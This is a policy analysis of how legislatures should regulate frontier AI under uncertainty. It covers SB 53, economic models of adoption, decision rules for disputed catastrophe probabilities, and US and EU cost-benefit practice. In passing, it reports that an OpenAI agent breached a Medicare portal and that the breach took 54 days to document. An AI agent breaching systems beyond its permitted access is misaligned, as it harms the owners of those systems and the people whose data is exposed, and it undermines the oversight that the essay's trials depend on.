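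A legislature can wait to regulate without giving up its power to do so later. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because Congress rarely passes laws and would probably not have replaced the state laws with federal ones. They would have Congress override state laws only after deciding on a federal approach. Rinehart's case for flexibility is also a reason to oppose a long moratorium, since states could not act even if the evidence became clear.

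### Using SB 53 to gather evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma, because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies check the companies' claims about those practices. This approach comes from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues.

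In terms of the example, SB 53 is a trial that might not show whether the programme works. If a one-period trial has only a 50 percent chance of showing this, it is worth $2 million instead of $5 million. It remains worth running as long as that chance is above one in six. A law that costs little can therefore be worth passing even if it produces rather poor evidence.

SB 53 may produce poor evidence because California has limited means of checking compliance. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. ARI is right about this gap. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Officials can learn which promises companies make and which incidents they report, but not whether the promises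 reduce harm. Illinois's audits should help from 2028, if the auditors are good enough.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs better ways to evaluate models and receive incident reports. They also expect the state's early decisions, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to require, to shape how it manages risk for years. That makes SB 53 harder to treat as a trial. Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, and another works at the state office that receives incident reports.

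### What do the economic models assume?

Three economic models address the related question of how quickly society should adopt AI when it might prove harmful. In these models, "delay" means slower adoption of AI, so it usually requires more regulation now. The models' conclusions differ mainly because their assumptions differ about how people discover harm and whether they can then stop using the technology.

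*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that harm shows up only when people use AI, and that wider use makes it easier to detect. Suppose AI brings $10 million of benefits per period but has a 30 percent chance of causing $40 million of harm per period. The expected harm in the first period is $12 million, so adopting AI loses $2 million on average. But if people adopt it fully, they will find out whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe, so the second period has an expected value of $7 million, and the two periods together are worth $5 million.

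Learning therefore lets society accept more risk. Without it, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. With it, and ignoring discounting, the limit is 40 percent. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft gives 67 percent because of a wrong sign, but the equation behind it gives 40.)

The case for speed weakens if people cannot stop using AI once they have started. Under Gans's equations, if the chance of harm is then 20 percent, AI looks worthwhile from the start, but it is best to adopt it two-thirds of the way and expand only if no harm appears. At 26 percent, AI looks slightly harmful on average, but adopting it a little under halfway is still best because what people learn is worth the risk. At 30 percent, it is best not to adopt it.

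In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes, regardless of how many use it. In their model, a disaster may or may not be coming, and each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. If it does, some industries will be unable to go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore conclude that industries should adopt the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

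In the main illustration, the technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using it could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent. Under the best plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

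Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology also does more damage, but this holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. The length of the delay also depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If it would take two, four years without a disaster would be as reassuring as 40 are in the illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution, and note that faster adoption could be best if it helped people learn or if regulation could prevent misuse.

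Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a limited trial when the risk of a new AI system is uncertain enough. A regulator first allows only some people to use the system, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw it. When the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the developer can release the system to everyone at once.

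The paper compares this plan with taxing developers for the harm they cause, and finds that the tax fails when developers are too optimistic. Using the figures above, society expects $12 million of harm from a system worth $10 million. A developer who believes the chance of harm is 5 percent expects to pay $2 million in tax, and so releases the system. The regulator could tax optimists more, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

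Their formula also shows why a developer might choose too large a trial. Suppose a system has a million potential users, a trial with 100,000 would certainly reveal its risks, and a trial with a quarter as many would have a 50% chance of revealing them. If the expected later gain per user is a tenth of the expected loss per user during the trial, the best trial has 25,000 users. A developer who thinks the loss is only half as large as it is would choose 100,000.

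Regulators already use similar trials, often called sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted them since the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015. They also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a limited trial that a developer chose to run.

A trial has no value in their model if the developer cannot withdraw the system afterwards. The regulator then has to allow or forbid the release based on what it already knows. This seriously limits the value of trials for AI models whose weights the developer publishes, because anyone can keep a copy.

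Whether to assume that people learn about a harm before release or through use depends on the harm. A laboratory can measure an AI's hacking skills before release, but it would struggle to predict how years of chatbot use affect students. Waiting for real use to reveal whether AI helps someone cause a pandemic would be reckless. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, where expanding use risks spreading a dangerous technology and waiting delays its benefits.

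All of these approaches also need someone to notice the harm. Gans treats a period without visible damage as good news, but OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. If harm goes unnoticed, a trial can make a dangerous system look safe.

### Do rules lapse when they fail?

In the example, a trial is worth $5 million only if the legislature ends a failed programme. If it never does, the trial becomes the permanent commitment and loses $2 million. If failed programmes survive 71 percent of the time, the trial breaks even.

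There is good evidence that policies last. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that US voters had narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so comparing them isolates the effect of the vote. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had failed. He found similar patterns for ordinary legislation, including in Congress.

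The 80 percent includes policies that people kept because they worked, so the figure for failed policies is probably lower, but it could still be high enough to ruin a trial. Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once a government commits to them, which is one reason they give for avoiding detailed rules now.

But the same study weakens the case for waiting. More than 60 percent of the policies that barely failed were still not in force a century later, so a legislature that declines to act may not return to the subject when the evidence improves. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock. If a legislature acted on favorable evidence only 40 percent of the time, waiting for a free answer would be worth $2.4 million instead of $6 million.

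### Keeping the choice open

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cautions that a series of decisions is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision to make when the time comes. A law can provide these through pilots, expiry dates, preset triggers and planned reviews. The table applies them to the example, using invented chances of success.

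| Design | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme with no expiry date | A failed programme survives half the time | $1.5 million |
| Programme that expires after one period | The legislature renews a successful programme half the time | $2 million |
| The same, with a planned review | The review raises the chance of renewal to 80% | $3.8 million |
| Pilot at a tenth of the scale | Half the chance of revealing whether the programme works | $2.9 million |
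| Waiting, with no trigger | The answer arrives, but the legislature acts on good news half the time | $3 million |
| Waiting, with a preset trigger | The answer arrives and the programme starts automatically if it would work | $6 million |

A pilot limits the losses if a measure works badly, but it may be too small to provide much evidence. If ten developers are subject to audits, a state could choose five at random to start a year early, then compare them with the other five. This would show how many flaws auditors find and how quickly developers fix them. Five companies are too few to show any effect on rare accidents.

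An expiry date ends a failed programme unless legislators vote to keep it. But they may also let a good programme lapse. An early expiry date can spoil the trial too, because an accounting firm has little reason to train AI auditors for a duty that might last a year. An expiry date three or four years after the first audits would give firms more reason to invest and officials more results to judge.

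A planned review is useful only if someone must act on it. The law could specify which figures officials will collect, such as the share of reported flaws that developers fix within 90 days, and require a vote once the review is published. Choosing the figures before the programme starts makes it harder for supporters or opponents to pick whichever results suit them.

Preset triggers bring a rule into force when a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. They avoid a slow legislative debate in an emergency, but the trigger has to measure the right thing and someone has to decide whether it has been met. Although Anthropic's policy had a numerical threshold for faster AI research, the company and METR described Anthropic's position differently. An independent body should therefore make the decision, using data the developer must provide.

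Triggers and definitions also need updating. Winter and Bullock use California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example, because it would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek reported a training budget of less than $6 million. That figure was incomplete, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly the threshold became obsolete. Their proposal to let an agency revise the definition, within limits that the legislature sets, is still sensible. The EU AI Act allows many such updates but fixes some basic definitions, including its focus on models rather than the companies that make them.

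These features work best for audits, developer reports and incident databases, whose costs mostly stop when the duty ends. An expiry date would do little for usage controls built into chips, because the controls would still be there after the rule expired. To learn whether such controls work, a government would do better to test them in a few data centres before requiring them in every chip.

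## How should one choose when the probabilities are disputed?

Many of the calculations so far depend on the probability of catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Their criticism applies to the survey figures that Jones cites.

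Nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, so forecasters cannot base its probability on similar past events, as motor insurers do for accidents. They also have no reliable theory of how AI will develop from which to calculate it, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less.

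Forecasters' track records don't show whom to believe about rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster scores better than this one. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare risks a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

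In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, Tokson (2024) objects that policymakers have long acted on risks they could only estimate, such as climate change and pandemics. He thinks forecasters can break the risk from AI into parts that have precedents: building a highly capable AI, failing to align it with human goals, and humanity losing out to it as other species have lost out to humans. But multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the three parts had chances of 30, 20 and 10 percent, the combined risk would be 0.6 percent. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be from 0.02 to 16 percent.

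Farber notes in *Uncertainty* (2012) that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. That is a poor precedent, because a risk can exist even if nobody can measure it.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader points out in a comment below their essay that this last claim is also a confident prediction about an uncertain future. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Tokson mainly about the burden of proof. They place it on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, while Tokson thinks a serious warning from experts is enough to justify some regulation.

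### Three rules and one table

Decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe three common rules:

- **Expected value:** choose the policy with the lowest expected loss.
- **Maximin:** compare the policies' worst outcomes and choose the least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in 1950.
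- **Minimax regret:** for each possible state of the world, work out how much worse a policy does than the best choice in hindsight. That shortfall is its regret. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic.

The table applies all three to invented losses, in billions of dollars. The expected losses assume a 5 percent chance that AI is dangerous and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that audits work.

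| Policy | AI proves safe | Dangerous, audits work | Dangerous, audits fail | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 60 |
| Audits | 1 | 51 | 101 | **4.75** | 101 | 61 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | **40** |

Audits have the lowest expected loss by a narrow margin, but both maximin and minimax regret favour the ban. If AI is dangerous and audits fail, a legislature that chose audits loses 101 when it could have lost 40, a regret of 61. The ban's largest regret is 40, if AI proves safe.

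People who disagree about the probability of danger can still agree on which option has the highest expected value. If audits have an even chance of working, doing nothing is best when the chance of danger is below 4 percent, audits are best between 4 and 52 percent, and the ban is best above that. Someone who believes 5 percent and someone who believes 50 percent should both choose audits. People who believe 3 and 5 percent should choose differently, even though their estimates are much closer, because the 4 percent threshold falls between them.

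### The list of possibilities

Maximin and minimax regret avoid the argument over probabilities, but their results depend heavily on which states the analyst lists. If the analyst leaves out the state in which audits fail, the largest regret from audits falls from 61 to 11, and minimax regret favours audits. Maximin still favours the ban, because audits could lead to a loss of 51. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the two rules agree only in special cases.

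Adding a state can change the result just as much. The table assumes that a ban always works. Suppose developers might evade it by moving abroad, so that society loses 40 from the ban and still suffers the loss of 100. The ban's worst loss becomes 140 and its largest regret 89, in the case where audits would have worked. Both rules now favour doing nothing, even though nobody has said how likely evasion is. With a 50 percent chance of evasion if AI is dangerous, the ban's expected loss would rise only from 40 to 42.5, and audits would still be best on average.

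The ranking also depends on which policies are on the list. In the original table, the largest regret is 60 for doing nothing and 61 for audits. If legislators drop the ban because it could never pass, the figures become 49 and 1, which reverses the order of the two remaining policies. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that this problem is very widespread when planners use regret. Manski (2019) argues in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that keeping the same order is not a virtue in itself. He may be right in theory, but accepting such reversals would let a lobbyist change the recommendation by adding an extreme proposal.

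If the ban is not an option, maximin favours doing nothing over audits, because the worst outcome is a loss of 101 with audits and 100 without them. This is awkward for Tokson, who uses maximin to defend regulation and describes California's vetoed SB 1047, which set basic safety requirements, as a small step in the right direction. Maximin supports a measure only if it makes the worst outcome less bad, so it does not support a modest measure that might fail.

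Treating every state as equally likely does not solve the problem, because the choice then depends on which states the analyst lists. With three states, the average losses are 67 for doing nothing, 51 for audits and 40 for the ban. If the analyst leaves out the state in which audits fail, the averages become 50, 26 and 40, and audits replace the ban as the option with the lowest loss. The ranking changes partly because listing two dangerous states gave danger a two-thirds chance without any evidence for it.

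### When is it sensible to plan for the worst?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes in *Maximin* (2020) that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he allows exceptions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he discusses a stricter test that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took from John Rawls. It requires that nobody has reliable probabilities, that people care little about what they give up by playing safe, and that the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic.

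Gardiner compares two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is the better choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Policy choices are rarely so easy. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. A society that paid to prevent every possible catastrophe could also have no money left to prevent lesser harms that were almost certain.

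Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. An analyst can often answer both questions without probabilities. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, regulators following maximin would ban it, which is hard to defend. In the table above, the ban removes the worst losses but leads to a loss of 40 if AI is safe. Audits add a loss of only 1, but they leave the worst loss in place. Neither policy clearly passes the test. Sunstein still thinks strong protection is reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

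Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a reason to worry about extreme losses while still using expected value. His argument concerns "fat tails", where the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. For a simplified example, suppose each disaster is ten times as costly as the one before but a fifth as likely:

| Loss | Probability | Expected loss |
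|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $20 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 25,000 | $40 million |

The total expected harm keeps growing as the analyst adds larger disasters, so it depends mostly on the largest disaster included. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives a similar result when people do not know how widely outcomes could vary. Past data contain too few extreme events to settle how likely they are, and each further loss hurts more as people become poorer. The expected harm can then grow without limit unless the analyst sets a maximum.

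That maximum can decide the answer. In one of his examples, society should give up 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life, assuming that avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption. At 100 times, roughly what he suggests for an ordinary human life, the answer falls to 33 percent. Nordhaus (2010) responds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion.

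Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes besides climate change, which he considers more worrying. He gives a good reason not to treat a small, uncertain probability as zero, but legislators still need evidence that a measure would lower that probability.

### Precaution and innovation

Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a serious threat before they have proof of harm. Some versions are much stronger than others. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares them with versions of the innovation principle, under which governments should consider how regulation affects innovation.

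| Version | Precautionary principle | Innovation principle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection | Count what society loses when regulation blocks a useful technology |
| Super-strong | Forbid a risky activity until evidence shows that it will do no harm | Allow new technology by default and deal with most problems later |

The main objection to strong precaution is that regulation carries risks too. Kaivanto describes how governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A ban on advanced AI could similarly delay medical advances or move development to less careful countries. Because the ban carries these possible risks, a rule that forbade every step with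 a possible risk would also forbid the ban.

A better argument for early action is that some harms spread. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the harm from delay can multiply, while the burden of a safeguard only adds up. If a failure doubled in size every week, ten weeks of delay would make it about 1,000 times larger, but keeping a safeguard in place for ten weeks would be only ten times the burden of keeping it for one. This supports precaution against AI failures that could spread quickly between connected systems, but not against every possible harm from AI.

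Kaivanto shows that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both treat costs as finite and comparable. He compares the expected costs of two mistakes:

ratio = (chance of safety × cost of wrongly blocking) / (chance of danger × cost of wrongly allowing)

In the original table, wrongly banning safe AI costs 40, and wrongly allowing dangerous AI costs 60 more than banning it. With a 5 percent chance of danger, the ratio of these expected costs is (0.95 × 40) / (0.05 × 60), or about 12.7. If no test can distinguish safe AI from dangerous AI, regulators should allow the technology when the ratio is above 1 and block it when the ratio is below 1. This may help explain why the debate is so polarised. People who distrust the tests have no reason to wait for results, so even a small disagreement about costs can put them on opposite sides.

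With good tests, regulators can take a middle course of waiting and monitoring. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve, and dangerous systems score on average two standard deviations higher than safe ones. Regulators should ban a system only if it scores very high. That policy would catch 39 percent of dangerous systems, wrongly ban about 1 percent of safe ones, and reduce the expected loss from 5 to about 4.3, before counting the cost of testing. If the gap were only half a standard deviation, practically no system would score high enough to justify a ban.

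The method requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be. Kaivanto thinks this is possible for specific uses of AI, such as medical devices, but not for general-purpose models, which the frontier laws cover, because nobody can list everything people might do with them.

### Choices that survive the dispute

Robust decision making tests policies against many plausible sets of assumptions to find a policy that performs acceptably under most of them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes its use in climate economics to find the strategies least sensitive to mistaken assumptions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model, calculated expected values within each, then used minimax regret to compare policies across them.

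A legislature could do the same with experts' estimates of AI risk. The next table shows which policy has the lowest expected loss under different assumptions. The first three probabilities come from the AI experts in the forecasting tournament, and the last is much higher. The probabilities are only illustrative, because the experts were estimating the chance of extinction, not of a $100 billion loss.

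| Chance that AI is dangerous | Audits work 10% of the time | Audits work 50% of the time | Audits work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 3% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Audits |
| 12% | Do nothing | Audits | Audits |
| 50% | Ban | Audits | Audits |

If audits have an even chance of working, choosing them costs at most 0.94 more than the best policy for any probability estimate between 0.25 and 12 percent. Doing nothing could cost 2 more than the best policy, and a ban almost 40 more. Minimax regret therefore favours audits when the analyst applies it to the experts' estimates, although it favoured the ban when applied to individual outcomes. Applying it to the estimates seems more sensible for most AI measures, because this uses what experts know without assuming that any one of them is right. The result still depends on whose estimates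 the analyst includes.

Some conclusions hold under all the rules. If two audit regimes work equally well and one costs more, the legislature should reject the more expensive one. A measure whose ordinary benefits exceed its cost is also better than doing nothing. If audits prevented everyday failures worth 1.5, the losses with audits in the three states would be −0.5, 49.5 and 99.5, each lower than the loss from doing nothing. Such a measure would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, and Tokson would have no reason to object.

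When the ordinary benefits of audits do not cover their cost, better evidence about how often audits work can still reduce the disagreement. On the original figures, audits have a lower expected loss than doing nothing if the chance of danger multiplied by the chance that audits work is more than 2 percent. If the chance of danger is 3 percent, audits need to work more than two-thirds of the time. A reversible trial could provide evidence of how often they work, even if experts never agree on the chance of catastrophe.

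The case for a ban depends much more on the choice of decision rule. On these figures, its supporters must either defend a probability of danger above about 40 percent or explain why legislators should ignore probabilities. If they choose maximin, they also have to show that developers could not evade the ban.

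## Does official cost-benefit analysis change what governments do?

Official cost-benefit analysis rarely seems to determine whether a government regulates, but it can affect how many companies a rule covers and when it starts. Most of the evidence comes from subjects other than frontier AI.

### How a federal rule is made

A US federal agency that wants to issue a major rule drafts it and estimates its costs and benefits. It sends the draft and the estimates to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office of roughly 50 people, which reviews the analysis and gathers objections from other departments. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment, revises it and submits the final version for another review, after which opponents can sue.

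OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines an economically significant rule as one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, or that materially harms such things as jobs, competition or public safety. Benefits count towards the $100 million. A rule requiring reports from AI developers might cost only $5 million a year, but it would reach the threshold if the agency claimed that the reports would lower the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

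The White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, Circular A-4, covers how to value lives, discount future effects and handle uncertainty, according to PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-4* (2026). President Biden's 2023 version lowered the discount rate to 2 percent, which gives later benefits more weight. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version, which uses 3 and 7 percent. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe any benefits they cannot value in dollars and, if those benefits could affect the decision, carry out a break-even analysis.

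Trump's order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. A rule's benefits do not count towards the offset, so even an excellent analysis would not satisfy this requirement. A similar policy in his first term may have had little effect. The Government Accountability Office examined nine deregulatory actions from that period, and officials said eight would probably have gone ahead without the policy.

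### What judges check

Courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning was "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, an agency usually has to explain its choices reasonably, but other experts don't have to agree with them. In 2013, a federal appeals court upheld a financial rule although the regulator had not estimated how much the rule would reduce the risk of a crisis, saying "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable".

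That reasoning should help an agency defend an AI rule whose benefits nobody can measure. Sunstein argues that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a break-even analysis, although including one would be wiser. But in 2011, the same appeals court struck down a rule on shareholder nominations because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not adequately assessed its economic effects.

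### Could the analysis stop an AI rule?

A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 examined whether cost-benefit requirements could stop federal rules on frontier AI. Its author reviewed academic literature and spoke to a few administrative lawyers. Most of the conclusions drew on the views of two to four people, and the author called the resulting understanding "rickety".

The study reports that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review and that about 30 percent of rules challenged in court lose. If opponents sued over every rule that survived review, about a third of all rules would fail, either in review or in court. Few of these failures would result from poor cost-benefit analysis, because agencies also withdraw rules for political reasons and most lawsuits concern procedure or other legal questions.

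The study tentatively suggests that agencies often decide first and write the analysis afterwards. Cecot and Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA can do little with an analysis that has hardly any numbers. The author guesses that fewer than 15 percent of rules have an analysis good enough to shape them, and that these are mostly narrow, technical rules. When a president strongly wants a rule, political support usually outweighs OIRA's objections.

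This is reasonable evidence that the analysis seldom blocks a rule, but the 6 percent figure could understate its influence. Staff who expect a bad review may weaken or abandon a rule before OIRA sees it, and a count of withdrawals would miss those cases.

The legal position has also changed since the study was written. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024, before the study was published. Judges now decide for themselves what the law allows. An agency that relied on an older law to regulate frontier AI would have to convince them that Congress had given it that power, however large the estimated benefits.

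OIRA's influence also depends on the president. In 2001, under George W. Bush, it sent 14 rules back to agencies with public criticism, which it had not done under Bill Clinton. Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes a memorandum intended to speed up reviews of deregulatory actions. Faster reviews leave less time to check what the public would lose if an agency repealed a rule.

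### Laws that avoid the process

Legislators do not have to follow any of these steps when they pass a law. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore needed no full estimate of costs and benefits, and Congress could enact the FRONTIER Act without one. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a federal bill would cost the government and whether it imposes large mandates, but not how much safety it would produce. If the Act passed, the Commerce Department would still have to follow the rulemaking process when it changed the Act's thresholds by rule.

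Export controls on AI chips also avoid part of the process, because federal law exempts them from the usual public comment requirements and from most court review of agency decisions. Many AI governance measures can thus become binding without the analysis that an ordinary safety rule would need.

### California's retreat

California requires a detailed assessment when an agency's rule would have an economic impact of more than $50 million. The state's privacy agency therefore had to analyse its rules on automated decisions, but the legislators who passed SB 53 did not have to produce an equivalent assessment.

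The privacy agency originally estimated that its package would cost $9.725 billion over ten years and produce $186 billion in benefits. On those figures, it had no economic reason to weaken the rules. But its board voted unanimously to do so after business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected, partly because of the cost, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. The revisions cut the package's first-year cost by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, as Privacy World reported. The cost of the automated-decision rules fell by the largest proportion, from $835 million to $143 million.

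The automated-decision rules were easy to criticize because the official analysis put no dollar value on their benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) put a dollar value only on reduced cybercrime, which it attributed to cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It described consumers' gains, such as less discrimination, only in words. A reader comparing the dollar figures would have seen a large cost for the automated-decision rules and no benefit.

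The cost estimate probably influenced the outcome, but there were other pressures. Newsom also argued that the agency was exceeding its legal authority, and two leaders seen as favouring consumers had recently left.

The estimate of benefits had surprisingly little influence for its size. It rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even after the agency narrowed the rules. Almost all of the increase comes from starting the ten-year period a year later. In the original estimate, benefits grew by about half every year, from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66 billion in 2036. Dropping 2027 and extending the same growth to 2037 adds about $100 billion.

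The new estimate for 2037 is $111 billion, more than a fifth of the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues used for worldwide cybercrime losses. One state's privacy rules seem unlikely to prevent that much crime. The package could still be worthwhile, because its $4.835 billion cost is 1.7 percent of the claimed benefits.

The final comparison of alternatives is also unreliable. The table shows the ten-year figures from the California Privacy Protection Agency's official form.

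| Option | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Less strict alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

In the agency's table, the less strict alternative costs more than the adopted rules, and the stricter one prevents less crime. The agency probably updated the figures for its own rules but kept the old ones for the alternatives. Legislators could not use the table to judge whether the agency had chosen the best option.

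### Europe's estimates before and after the AI Act

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the European Commission's impact assessments internally, rejected the first assessment of the AI Act in December 2020. Among other problems, the draft did not properly explain the policy options, show how large the costs were for the AI systems the Act would regulate, or define success.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) approved the second version of the assessment in March 2021 and noted substantial improvements, but still criticized it for not justifying its cost estimates or giving their sources. Review improved the document, but the benefits table listed the Act's main benefit, a reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable".

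The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total compliance cost for high-risk AI at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Opponents soon circulated a figure of €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), whose researchers had worked on the underlying cost study, objected that this misused their figures. The researchers had estimated that an entirely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already had such a system would pay much less.

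In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission proposed loosening it through a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The table shows the annual savings that the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) claimed for the AI changes.

| Change | Claimed saving a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
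| Delay high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68–204 million | Missing standards would raise costs by 34% |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | Governments need 62 fewer staff |
| Simplify documents for medium-sized companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| End registration of certain exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

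The total is about €297 million to €433 million. More than half comes from removing the staff-training duty, which legislators added after the 2021 assessment. The second analysis therefore counted a saving from removing a cost that the first never included. Without this item, the total is €74 million to €210 million.

The estimate for the delay builds on the 2021 cost figures, because the Commission had "no reliable calculations" of what companies were spending. It also relies on a survey with only 44 responses. The 34 percent average seems to treat the 40 percent of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But the delay is temporary, so companies would not save this amount every year indefinitely.

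The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for estimating savings without considering the costs of its changes. For example, regulators might find it harder to supervise AI systems that companies no longer have to register. Hiring three more officials, at the Commission's figure of €60,000 a year each, would cost more than the €148,500 companies would save. Delaying the high-risk rules also delays whatever protection they provide.

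This analysis also appears to have followed a political decision, because the Commission had already set a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25 percent for all businesses and 35 percent for smaller ones.

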